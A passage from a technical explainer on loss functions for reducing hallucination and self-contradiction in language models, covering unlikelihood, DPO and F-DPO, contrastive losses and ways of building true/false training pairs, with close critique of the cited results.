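The tokens of a contradiction became about 20 times less likely on average, with little harm to ordinary conversation. The model also used the context to determine which phrases to avoid. In the earlier example of a speaker who did not like running, the perplexity of "I love running" rose to 226.9 and that of "I despise running" fell to 9.4. When the speaker said they liked running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 3.1 and "I despise running" had one of 247.1.

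In the second row of the table, lines that matched only through their triples became less likely, although the likelihood loss was supposed to make them more likely. They scored higher than the contradictions more often only because the likelihood of the contradictions fell much further. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop. One plausible cause is that both kinds of line repeat the topic words of the first sentence, so penalising every word of a contradiction also makes the matching lines less likely.

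The drop did not recur when the researchers used whole conversations as the prefix. The perplexity of triple-entailed lines improved from 23.3 to 21.5, and that of neutral lines from 45.1 to 40.3. The perplexity of contradictions also rose less, from 35.9 to 63.5. The model ranked the neutral line higher in 69.8% of pairs, up from 36.8%, and the perplexity of ordinary conversation rose from 11.4 to 11.8.

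The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The baseline had trained on Reddit and ordinary persona conversations, while the new model had also seen hundreds of thousands of consistent lines from Dialogue NLI. A third model, trained on those lines without the penalty, would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the extra data. The consistent lines alone seem unlikely to make contradictions 20 times less probable per token, but they could account for part of the smaller change in whole conversations. Li and colleagues also scored only lines they supplied, and did not count how often the model contradicted itself in text it generated.

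### Which tokens deserve the penalty

Most of the words in a false sentence are usually fine, but Li and colleagues' loss penalised the whole sentence. In one of their examples, a speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years, and the contradiction repeats the sentence with "fifteen" in place of "12".

Suppose the prefix is "Yo-Yo Ma was born" and the false continuation is "in London in 1955". The year is correct. With invented but ordinary probabilities, the downward pushes are:

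| Token | Probability | Negative likelihood push | Unlikelihood push |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| London | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| in | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1955 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The unlikelihood loss pushes hardest on the first "in" and on "1955", which are correct and are the two tokens that the model predicts most confidently. "London", the only error, receives 0.20 of a total push of 2.20, or 9%. Negative likelihood directs 44% of its push at "London", which is better, but it keeps pushing after the probability of "London" has fallen to near zero.

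Lowering the probability of the first "in" matters because the true continuation also starts with it. If that probability drops from 0.90 to 0.60, the probability of "in Paris" drops by a third, even if the probability of "Paris" after "in" stays the same.

Applying the unlikelihood formula once to the whole continuation does not solve the problem. The pushes would keep the same proportions as under negative likelihood, but the formula would multiply them all by the odds of the whole continuation. The four tokens have a joint probability of 0.043, so the push on "London" would be only 0.036. For a sentence of ordinary length, the push would be practically zero.

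It is better to penalise only the tokens that make the continuation false. Zhang and colleagues propose penalising a token if the text up to and including it is no longer acceptable. If someone was born in New Jersey and the model writes "New York", the error is in "York", because "New" could still have been followed by "Jersey". In practice, they simplify this by marking a bad phrase from its first token, which they consider reasonable as long as good replacements do not begin the same way.

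Some errors have no obvious location. In the FACTOR example about Donne, who became a chief justice after his term in the Cook Islands, one false version changes "After" to "Before". The words "Before his term" could still begin a true sentence about him. The sentence becomes false only when it names the later post, and the words for that post are the same in the true version. Following the rule strictly would therefore penalise those words because of what came before them, and the penalty might spread to the true sentence.

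When a false phrase does have a clear start, some evidence supports concentrating the penalty there. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested whether simple measures of uncertainty could separate hallucinated tokens from the rest. It used answers from three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. For the first token of a passage, the AUC was close to 0.8, though it varied widely between answers. For later tokens it was barely above 0.5. This fits the idea that a model is uncertain before an error and then continues it fluently. The first token is also where the model is most likely to have alternatives that could take up the probability removed by the penalty. But Snel and Oh studied detection and did not train a model with penalties on first tokens alone.

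Labelling where a hallucination occurs may take less extra work than it seems to, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, annotators generally have to find a hallucination before they can mark a text as containing one. Mask-DPO, a later preference method, works at the coarser level of sentences and does not penalise the true sentences in a rejected answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested both losses with token labels. They used T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, which they had trained to summarise news articles. An automated heuristic flagged hallucinations in 21.3% of its summaries. They then trained the model on its own summaries, applying a penalty to the flagged tokens and the likelihood loss to all others. At settings chosen to remove at least three quarters of the hallucinations, negative likelihood reduced the rate to 3.1% and unlikelihood reduced it to 3.4%.

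Both methods also changed a lot of text that needed no correction. The heuristic flagged nothing in nearly 79% of the original summaries, yet only 1.5% of the summaries were word-for-word the same after negative likelihood training and 8.2% after unlikelihood training. Some of those changes could be harmless rewording, but the new summaries also contained more obvious disfluencies. When the researchers removed the likelihood loss on the unflagged tokens, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. The low hallucination rates should also be treated with some caution, because the same heuristic supplied the training labels and judged the final summaries.

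Choosing carefully which tokens to penalise helps but is not always essential. To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues tried penalising random tokens in the model's output instead of those in repeated phrases. This also worked, though less well. Repetition may be an easier case than factual error, because a random token in highly repetitive text has a good chance of belonging to a repeat, while one in a mostly accurate biography is far more likely to be correct.

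### Unlikelihood on larger models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 apply an unlikelihood loss to mathematical reasoning in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Solutions can run to thousands of tokens, so the choice of which tokens to penalise, and how heavily, matters even more than it does for a one-sentence claim.

In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) penalised every token of 50,000 wrong solutions. They chose the wrong solutions with the lowest perplexity, those in which the model was most confident, and trained at the same time on 50,000 correct solutions with high perplexity. The weight on the penalty was only 0.0001.

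The penalty itself contributed little. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the model has one attempt at each problem. The results in the last two rows include a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems that software can check.

| Model and stage | Correct solutions only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, fine-tuned | 26.2% | 25.6% |
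| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, fine-tuned | 38.8% | 37.0% |
| 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 28.4% | 29.0% |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 41.3% | 41.3% |

Conventional fine-tuning on randomly chosen solutions reached 20.2% and 35.7%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of correct solutions. Accuracy was also sensitive to the penalty's weight. With the smaller model, raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.0003 lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems from 35.4% to 26.7%, although a weight of 0.0005 gave 30.2%.

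Mu and colleagues attribute the need for a small weight to the factor p/(1 − p), which they argue makes the gradients on all the other tokens explode. The factor does reach 99 when p is 0.99, but it multiplies the other tokens' probabilities, which then add up to only 0.01. The upward pushes on their logits therefore total 0.99, and no logit ever receives a push greater than one.

A likelier explanation is that the two losses are imbalanced on text the model predicts confidently. Suppose the same routine token, with a probability of 0.99, appears in both a correct and an incorrect solution. The likelihood loss pushes it up with a strength of 0.01, while the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with a strength of 0.99. In a long incorrect solution, the same strong downward push applies to every comma and familiar step of algebra. Giving the unlikelihood loss a very small weight limits these pushes,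 but it weakens the push on the actual mistake by the same factor.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, tried to filter out the routine tokens instead. Their model writes a solution and then an instruction designed to induce bad reasoning on that problem, such as to act as a careless reasoner. Two frozen copies of the original model score each token of the solution, one with the bad instruction and one without it. The penalty on a token is

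max(0, p_bad − p_plain) / (2 − p),

where p is its current probability in the model under training. The numerator, which Pei and colleagues call a gate, is zero unless the bad instruction makes the token more likely. A comma that has a probability of 0.99 either way receives almost no penalty. The denominator comes from passing the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid function, which keeps it between limits. Apart from the gate, the push on the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)². It vanishes when p is near zero or one and peaks at p = 2/3, so the loss no longer pushes hardest on the most confident predictions.

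The method needs no labelled answers. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model. It is less certain that the gate works by finding mistakes. Pei and colleagues found that it still gave "style" tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight, on average, as tokens that carry the mathematical task. That ratio is lower than the 5.4 for an existing method, which trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Replacing the bad instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles also gave competitive results, which is hard to explain if the benefit depends on identifying careless reasoning.

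Even with the gate and the bounded penalty, training needed an anchor term, which penalises the model for moving away from the original model's probabilities on the sampled tokens. When Pei and colleagues removed this term from the 4B run, the model's distance from the original fluctuated sharply, and training collapsed at around step 120.

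## Training on the gap between true and false

A penalty on "Vienna" lowers its probability without favouring "Paris" over "London", so training needs a second term to supply the right answer. A gap loss does both by comparing the true continuation, y⁺, with the false one, y⁻. The log-probability gap between them is g = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x).

Any function that falls as the gap g rises can serve as the loss. Training pushes the log-probability of the true continuation up and that of the false one down with equal strength, which is set by the slope of the loss. The four common versions differ mainly in how this strength changes as the gap widens. In the table, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0, and h is the growth in the gap since training began, which is g minus the gap under the reference model.

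| Loss | Formula | Strength of push | When the push stops | Parameters | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, m − g) | 1 while g is below m, then 0 | When g reaches m | m, the margin: the gap that the loss demands | No |
| Logistic | −log σ(g) | σ(−g) | Never entirely; below 0.01 once g passes 4.6 | None, or a factor that multiplies g | No |
| Softmax | −log [p(y⁺) / (p(y⁺) + Σ p(y⁻))] | 1 minus the true continuation's share of the total | Fades as that share nears 1 | The number of false continuations | Optional |
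| DPO | −log σ(βh) | β · σ(−βh) | Fades once h is several times 1/β | β: how far the gap moves before the push fades | Yes |

With only one false continuation, the softmax loss is the same as the logistic loss.

### One step on the Yo-Yo Ma example

When both continuations are single tokens at the same position, the softmax denominator cancels, so the gap equals the difference between their logits. A gap loss on "Paris" against "Vienna" therefore changes those two logits but not London's. The gap starts at ln(0.15/0.30), or −0.69. The table shows one step of size one, again applied directly to the logits. In the last column, the training data list both "London" and "Vienna" as false.

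| Next token | Before | Hinge, margin 1 | Logistic | Softmax, two false tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London (false) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Vienna (false) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Paris (true) | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Most of the probability that "Vienna" loses now goes to "Paris" instead of "London".

The hinge step widens the gap to 1.31, which exceeds the margin of 1, so the loss falls to zero and training on this pair ends. "London" is still the most likely answer. With this margin, the loss reaches zero once "Paris" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Vienna", and no margin directly constrains the probability of an answer outside the pair.

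The logistic loss keeps widening the gap, with a strength of 0.67 at the first step, 0.35 at the second and 0.21 at the third. After three steps, "Paris" has become slightly more probable than "London", at 0.443 against 0.436. This result assumes that the logits can move freely. In a real network, "Paris" could lose probability even as the gap widens.

The softmax loss makes "Paris" more probable than "London" in one step because it includes "London" among the false continuations. It pushes each false continuation down in proportion to its current probability, with a strength of 0.53 for "London" and 0.32 for "Vienna". In this example, knowing which false answers the model gives high probability matters more than choosing between the hinge and logistic losses.

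### What the reference model changes

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the growth h is zero for every pair. DPO therefore pushes on all pairs with the same strength, β/2, including those the model already ranks correctly. Suppose, for example, that after "Yo-Yo Ma plays the" the model gives "cello" a probability of 0.90 and "violin" 0.01.

| Pair | Gap | Hinge push, margin 1 | Logistic push | DPO push, β = 0.1 |
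|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris / Vienna | −0.69 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| cello / violin | 4.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because the learning rate can scale a whole column up or down. The hinge loss doesn't push on the second pair and the logistic loss barely does, while DPO pushes equally hard on both pairs. If a model already ranks 70% of the training pairs correctly, 70% of DPO's initial push goes to pairs that need no correction. DPO's push also doesn't drop sharply when a wrong ranking becomes right. It has only fallen from 0.050 to 0.048 when the gap between "Paris" and "Vienna" reaches zero.

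Measuring the gap relative to a reference model helps when the continuations are long. A true continuation that is 30 tokens longer than the false one may start with a gap of −60 only because of its length. A hinge or logistic loss on that gap would apply a full-strength gradient until the model closed it. DPO subtracts the starting gap, so length and rare words do not initially count against the true continuation.

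The parameter β controls how large h gets before the push fades. At β = 0.1, the push falls to a tenth of its starting strength when h reaches 29, by which point the odds of the true continuation against the false one have grown by a factor of about six trillion. That is a very large change for a one-word answer, but over 200 tokens it averages only 0.15 of h per token. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for β. At 0.5, the push begins five times as strong and falls to a tenth at h = 5.9. *dpo trainer*, a guide to the training library TRL, describes a higher β as keeping the model closer to the reference model. This can happen even though each pair starts with a harder push, because the push fades at a smaller h.

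Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes several variants that change the stopping point:

- Its hinge option sets the margin to 1/β, so β = 0.1 means a margin of 10. The option applies the hinge to the gap relative to the reference model, so every pair starts at zero and inside the margin. It therefore does not skip pairs that the model already ranks correctly.
- IPO replaces the sigmoid with a finite target for the gap, which grows as β shrinks, and uses average rather than summed log-probabilities. If the gap overshoots the target, the push reverses.
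- Label smoothing assumes that some fraction of the labels are backwards. If that fraction is 10%, the push reaches zero when βh = ln 9, or h = 22 at β = 0.1, and then reverses.

Label smoothing is useful when an automated fact-checker labels the pairs, because some of the labels will be wrong. It makes training less sensitive to random errors, but it doesn't correct for a checker that consistently errs in one direction.

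### Shared wording and unequal length

The last section showed that most of the unlikelihood loss's push falls on the harmless words of "in London in 1955". A gap loss partly avoids this. If the true continuation is "in Paris in 1955", both continuations begin with the same "in" after the same prefix, so its log-probability cancels in the difference and the model receives no push on it. The later words "in 1955" do not cancel exactly, because they follow different cities, but the loss pushes their probability up after "Paris" and down after "London". Most of the net effect should therefore fall on the city.

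Averaging log-probabilities over tokens breaks this cancellation when the lengths differ. Suppose the true continuation has 8 tokens, the false one has 5, and they share the first 3. Each shared token gets a weight of 1/8 from the true side and −1/5 from the false side, a net −0.075. Training then lowers the probability of the shared tokens, even though the true continuation begins with them. Using pairs with equal token counts avoids this problem in training, as it does in testing.

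Pairs that share a long opening also focus training on the point where the texts diverge. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce repetition. It pairs a looping continuation with a fresh one that starts near the point where the loop begins, and trains with a margin loss. In a preliminary test without training, replacing two tokens where the loop began cut the share of repetitive texts from 26.6% to 10.8% when the model always chose its most likely token.

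Two long answers written separately share almost no text, and the rejected one usually contains many true sentences. An ordinary gap loss lowers the probability of these along with the false ones. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does not penalize the true sentences in the rejected answer and, in the preferred answer, trains only on the correct ones. This requires a correctness label for every sentence.

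### Training on groups of candidates

A gap loss can also compare groups of examples. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to reconstruct the reasoning that leads from a question to a given answer. With the likelihood loss alone, the model tended to ignore the answer, and some of its reasoning led to a wrong one. Korman attributes this to the answer being much shorter than the reasoning. Korman therefore added a hinge loss on the difference between the average log-probability of reasoning that had ended correctly and that of reasoning that had not, and kept the likelihood loss on the correct examples. The hinge loss needs no reference model.

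The trained model could then score answers by the same average log-probability. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given value, choosing among sampled answers by this score gave a correct answer 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a majority vote. The score was a good measure of correctness, at least in a task where the answer shows most of the working.

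In 2023, Lan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FactGen*, applied a hinge loss to whole rankings. They worked with BART, an older model that turns one text into another, for example a document into a summary. Their training had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task in the ordinary way.
2. Have it write 16 candidate outputs for each source text.
3. Rank the candidates with an automatic measure of consistency with the source.
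4. Apply a hinge loss to all 120 pairs of candidates, with a margin equal to λ times the difference in rank.

On XSum, a set of news summaries, λ was 0.1. Neighbours in the ranking needed a difference of 0.1 in average log-probability per token, and the best and worst candidates needed 1.5. Lan and colleagues added the likelihood loss on the reference text and gave the ranking loss a weight of 100. (Their printed formula for the score has an extra minus sign, which taken literally would reward the less consistent candidate. Their description makes clear that the score is the log-probability.)

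Without the special pretraining, the ranking loss raised FactCC, a classifier-based consistency score, from 22.5 to 41.0 on XSum. The paper's own version of unlikelihood training reached 23.9. But FactCC was also used to rank the training candidates, and other measures improved less or fell. SummaC, another consistency score, rose from 37.2 to 39.2, while QuestEval, which is based on question answering, fell from 45.9 to 44.4. Overlap with human-written summaries also fell. Adding the pretraining stage reversed most of these declines and left FactCC at 37.4. Human annotators judged this full version's summaries more factual than the original model's in 28.5% of cases, less factual in 12% and equal in the rest. The improvement was therefore real but much smaller than the FactCC scores suggest.

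The softmax loss is another way to use several candidates. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Feng, Ram and colleagues, 2025) combined it with a reference model, replacing each probability in the formula with the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's, raised to the power β. The paper used β = 5 and 11 negative continuations for each human-written one. At the start of training every ratio is one, so the loss pushes all 11 down equally, however probable they are under the model. Without a reference model, it would mainly push down the most probable.

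If the candidates are ranked, the loss can also use the ranking. It applies the softmax to the best candidate against all the others, then to the second best against those that remain, and so on. Feng and colleagues ranked candidates by how closely their embeddings, numerical summaries of meaning, matched the embedding of the human-written text. They then had GPT-3.5 compare OpenLlama-3B's output with human-written replies to instructions.

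| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Likelihood loss, 200 steps | 50.5% |
| Likelihood loss, 1,000 steps | 52.2% |
| DPO, one negative per prompt | 55.5% |
| Softmax, no ranking | 56.0% |
| Softmax with ranking | 64.3% |

Feng and colleagues credit the larger number of negatives for the advantage over DPO, but the softmax loss beat DPO by only half a point without ranking. Adding the ranking produced nearly all of the difference. The comparison is also confounded, because the DPO negatives were deliberately unhelpful replies from GPT-3.5, while the softmax negatives came from the model itself. It also measures general quality rather than truth.

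On Wikipedia text, where the negatives were continuations of other articles, the softmax loss alone scored 45.5%, against 50.8% for the likelihood loss. Averaging the weights of the two trained models, with 90% on the likelihood-trained one, gave 53.8%. A model can recognize a continuation from an unrelated article as wrong from its topic, so it learns little from it about telling a true claim from a plausible false one.

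### Losses on hidden representations

All the losses so far change the probability of a text directly. Another family, also called contrastive, works on hidden states, the vectors that a network computes inside its layers. *SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) used such a loss to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct follow a passage in its prompt instead of its memory.

The method takes a passage, a question and the correct answer from an existing dataset, and has the model write three bad answers and a paraphrase of the correct one. In one example, the question is when AM General granted Arnold Schwarzenegger's wish for a street-legal Humvee, and the correct answer is 1992. The first bad answer gives the right year but adds an invented promise of a film cameo, the second gives 1989, and the third mentions how many Humvees he owned.

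For each version, the network reads the passage, question and answer, and Fu takes the hidden state of the last token in the final layer. With s as the cosine similarity between the vector for the correct answer and the vector for another version, the loss is

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ].

Here s⁺ is the score for the paraphrase, and each s⁻ is the score for a bad answer. The temperature τ controls how much the loss concentrates on the bad answers whose vectors lie closest to the correct one. The loss uses no reference model. Its gradient shrinks as the paraphrase's vector moves close to the correct answer's and the bad answers' vectors move away.

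The formula resembles the softmax loss, but it contains no answer probabilities. The hidden state at the end of "1989" determines what the model would write after "1989". The probability of "1989" itself depends on the hidden state one step earlier, which the loss does not use directly. That probability can still change, because the same weights compute both states, but nothing in the loss determines whether it goes up or down. Anyone who trains this way should measure the log-probability gap separately.

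Fu tested the model on two sets of questions with misleading passages that contradict common sense. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 57.3% to 76.0% on one set and from 39.9% to 54.2% on the other. The best alternative, a change to how the model picks tokens, reached 69.8% and 52.9%. None of the alternatives involved training, so the results cannot show whether a representation loss works better than a gap loss on the same answers. Because the passages were false, a higher score also means that the model more readily repeats a falsehood from its prompt. Following the prompt is useful if it always contains trusted text, but the higher scores are not evidence that the model has become more accurate without such text.

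### F-DPO: correcting the labels and adding a margin

Preference data create a further problem for gap losses. People and model judges often prefer a confident, well-written false answer to a correct one, and DPO then trains the model towards the false answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, January 2026) addresses this with F-DPO, which adds two steps to DPO.

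The first step is label flipping. Every answer gets a label of 0 if it is factual and 1 if it is hallucinated. If the preferred answer has a 1 and the rejected answer a 0, the method reverses the preference. Every pair then contains two factual answers, two hallucinated ones, or a factual answer preferred to a hallucinated one.

The second step adds a margin λ to the pairs in which the two labels differ, so that their loss becomes

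−log σ(β(h − λ)).

All other pairs keep the ordinary DPO loss. The main experiments use λ = 100.

The effect of that number depends on β, which Chaduvula and colleagues do not report. They trained with TRL, where β defaults to 0.1. If they kept the default, the sigmoid's input starts at −10 instead of 0, and the push on these pairs compares with DPO's as follows.

| Growth in the gap, h | DPO push | F-DPO push, λ = 100 |
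|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 0.050 |

The margin therefore doubles the initial push and keeps it from fading until the gap has grown by about 100. It would also double the initial push at β = 0.5. The loss starts at 10 instead of 0.69, but the push cannot exceed β however large the margin. A margin of 20 gives a push of 0.088, and 50 gives 0.099. This fits the finding that results were strong at 20, stable between 50 and 100, and showed diminishing returns beyond that. F-DPO with λ = 100 is close to a loss that rises linearly as the gap shrinks, much like a hinge loss whose margin is too distant to matter.

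The training data began as about 80,000 preference pairs from a public collection called Skywork. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer without a reference corpus, so the labels reflect its own judgement. Its instructions were to mark anything vague, incomplete or unverifiable as hallucinated, so the labels don't distinguish unsupported claims from false ones. A language model also rewrote correct answers to include two or three subtle errors. After balancing, the set had 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with a factual answer preferred to a hallucinated one, 15,000 with two factual answers and 10,000 with two hallucinated ones. Doubling the push on the first group raises its share of the initial training signal from 44% to 62%.

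### What F-DPO changed in seven models

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers to held-out prompts for factuality and helpfulness, each from 0 to 10. A factuality score below 5 counted as a hallucination.

| Model | Hallucination rate: base | DPO | F-DPO | Helpfulness: base | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
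| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 | 7.90 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 | 4.76 | 5.92 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 | 7.21 | 7.33 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 7.50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 4.51 | 5.02 | 6.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 | 7.30 | 7.34 | 7.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 | 6.79 | 6.98 | 7.23 |

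Plain DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models while making all seven more helpful, as one would expect when preferences reward a good answer whether or not it is true. F-DPO had a lower rate than DPO in all seven models and a lower rate than the base model in six, but Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 0.098 to 0.116 relative to its base model. For Llama-3.2-1B, three runs with different random seeds gave nearly the same result (standard error 0.004).

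Chaduvula and colleagues also tried the two steps separately on five models.

| Model | DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.080 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.238 | 0.176 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.154 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.088 | 0.068 |

Flipping alone brought Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B back to about the level of their base models, which means that much of DPO's harm to those two came from the labels rather than the loss. The margin helped more than flipping in four of the five models, even though the wrongly ordered pairs were still in the data. The formula suggests that this is because the margin effectively removes those pairs from training. Their labels differ in the opposite direction, so the margin changes sign, the sigmoid's input starts at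 +10, and the gradient is almost zero.

The value of the 10,000 pairs with two hallucinated answers is less clear. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend keeping them, because removing them raised the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 0.008 to 0.024. But Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B did better without them, at 0.062 each.

The same model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the training answers and judged the results, so learning its consistent errors would count as an improvement. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample, which supports the judge's ratings in general but doesn't rule out such errors. The published examples also show that its factuality score reflects more than factual accuracy. When a prompt asked for a guide to breaking a government agency's encryption, the judge gave DPO's compliant answer 1 out of 10 because it promoted illegal acts, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. Some of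 the measured drop in hallucinations may therefore come from an increase in refusals.

TruthfulQA does not depend on that judge. On 500 of its questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO's answers as more cautious, and cautious wording is one of the clues to which TruthfulQA answers are true.

The gains nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions from outside the training data. GPT-4o-mini found few hallucinations there even in the base models, and F-DPO lowered the rate in four models and raised it in three. Helpfulness stayed the same or rose slightly in six models. In Qwen3-8B, which had gained the most on the held-out prompts, helpfulness fell from 8.21 to 8.00 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030. The judge had rated 49% of the base Qwen3-8B's answers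 inadequate on the held-out prompts, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Part of the drop in Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate on the held-out prompts, from 0.424 to 0.084, may therefore reflect better-formed answers to one kind of prompt rather than better knowledge of the facts.

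## Making false continuations by altering true text

A gap loss needs pairs of true and false continuations. The easiest way to make many of them is to alter trusted text, because the true half of each pair already exists. Chaduvula and colleagues made some of their F-DPO pairs this way. The procedure used to build the FACTOR test also works for training. It involves changing one fact in a sentence from the reference corpus, checking that the altered sentence is fluent and that the source contradicts it, and keeping both versions as a pair. Studies differ mainly in how they change the fact.

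### Swapping names, dates and numbers

The simplest edit replaces one name with another. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, used it to train a summarisation model with 175 million parameters. Software marked the names, dates and numbers in each reference summary and replaced one of them with another item from the same category, taken either from the article or from elsewhere in the training data.

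In one example, the summary reports that Mikel Arteta, a former Arsenal midfielder, has taken a coaching job at Manchester City. One swap replaces him with Manuel Pellegrini, whom the article also mentions, and another replaces him with Wenger, a name taken from outside the article.

The program used only three categories: numbers, dates and everything else. The last category included people, places and organisations, so the rule could replace "Arteta" with "Manchester City" and produce "Former Arsenal midfielder Manchester City". A model can reject that phrase without using any facts about Arteta. Separate categories for people, places and organisations prevent such swaps.

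Wan and Bansal also corrected the reference summaries by replacing or deleting names that did not appear in the article. The table shows the sentence-level error rate, measured by an automatic checker, on news summaries (XSum), how-to guides (WikiHow) and headlines (Gigaword).

| Training | XSum | WikiHow | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swaps or corrections | 59.3% | 46.8% | 22.3% |
| Swaps within the article | 57.6% | 46.9% | 21.5% |
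| Swaps from outside | 59.1% | 46.8% | 20.9% |
| Corrected summaries only | 39.0% | 46.9% | 20.5% |
| Corrections and the better kind of swap | 38.9% | 44.6% | 20.0% |

On XSum, correcting the true half reduced errors by 20 points, while the best swaps reduced them by less than two. The deletion rule alone would have changed 75% of the XSum training summaries, so most of them contained a name that the article did not support. On WikiHow, correction and swapping helped only when Wan and Bansal combined them. A sentence copied from a trusted corpus needs less correction than these summaries did, but a summary or answer written about the corpus needs checking before it can serve as the true half.

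Swaps within the article worked better on XSum, perhaps because the other names in an article are plausible candidates for the same role. Wan and Bansal suggest that outside swaps did better on the other two datasets because those texts name few entities, but the differences on those datasets are under one point and come from single runs. The swaps may also have had little effect because the loss compared hidden representations of the article and the summary and did not directly lower the probability of the false version.

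### Choosing edits from a typology of errors

Swapping names cannot turn "School may be cancelled today" into "School is cancelled today". In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) started from the errors that models make, examining four models' summaries of 19 chat conversations. They sorted the errors into eight types: missing information, redundant information, wrong circumstances, wrong references to people, wrong objects, negation, tense, and modality (confusing what may happen with what will). Missing information and wrong references made up about 45% of the errors.

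They then designed five ways to make bad summaries, each aimed at particular types.

| Method | Main target |
|---|---|
| Swap nouns within the reference summary | Wrong references and objects |
| Swap verbs within the reference summary | Wrong circumstances |
| Hide numbers and years in the conversation, then have the model summarise it | Wrong circumstances |
| Delete 30% of the conversation's sentences, then have the model summarise it | Missing information |
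| Replace mentions of people in the conversation, then have the model summarise it | Wrong references |

The last three methods corrupt the source and have the model summarise what remains. The resulting summaries are fluent but may not be false, since the deleted sentences may not have mattered. A summary that only omits something isn't false, and penalising it trains the model to be complete rather than accurate. Swapping nouns can also fail to produce a false sentence, since "Hannah met Amanda" means the same as "Amanda met Hannah".

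Tang and colleagues had annotators check summaries of 100 conversations. The share of summaries with a wrong reference fell from 37% to 17% for BART, from 25% to 18% for Pegasus and from 46% to 13% for T5. The share with a wrong object, which the noun swaps also targeted, fell from 10% to 6% for BART but rose from 4% to 7% for Pegasus and from 2% to 7% for T5. The changes were less consistent on 20 longer meetings. Six of the seven annotators had co-written the paper, although they did not know which model had produced each summary.

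The method included a second new loss, which trained the model to recognise whether two words came from the same speaker. Tang and colleagues did not test either loss without the other, so the results do not show how much the bad summaries contributed. They think the speaker loss probably explains the large drop in wrong references.

*Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025) has a shorter list of edit types that suits encyclopedic text better. Factual edits change who did something ("Newton developed the theory of relativity"), and temporal edits change dates, such as moving the end of the Second World War to 1944. Quantitative edits change numbers, such as giving the human heart three chambers, and logical edits reverse cause and effect ("Wet streets cause rain"). The paper uses these edits to detect hallucinations, but they would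 also work as a template for training pairs. Setting a quota for each type keeps the easiest edit, usually a changed year, from filling the dataset.

### Borrowing phrases from similar text

Replacing a name with a random one often produces an error unlike those a model actually makes. In *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022), Sun, Shi and colleagues looked for replacements that their model was likely to confuse with the truth. They used their method, MixCL, to train the 400-million-parameter model BART-Large to hold conversations about topics in Wikipedia.

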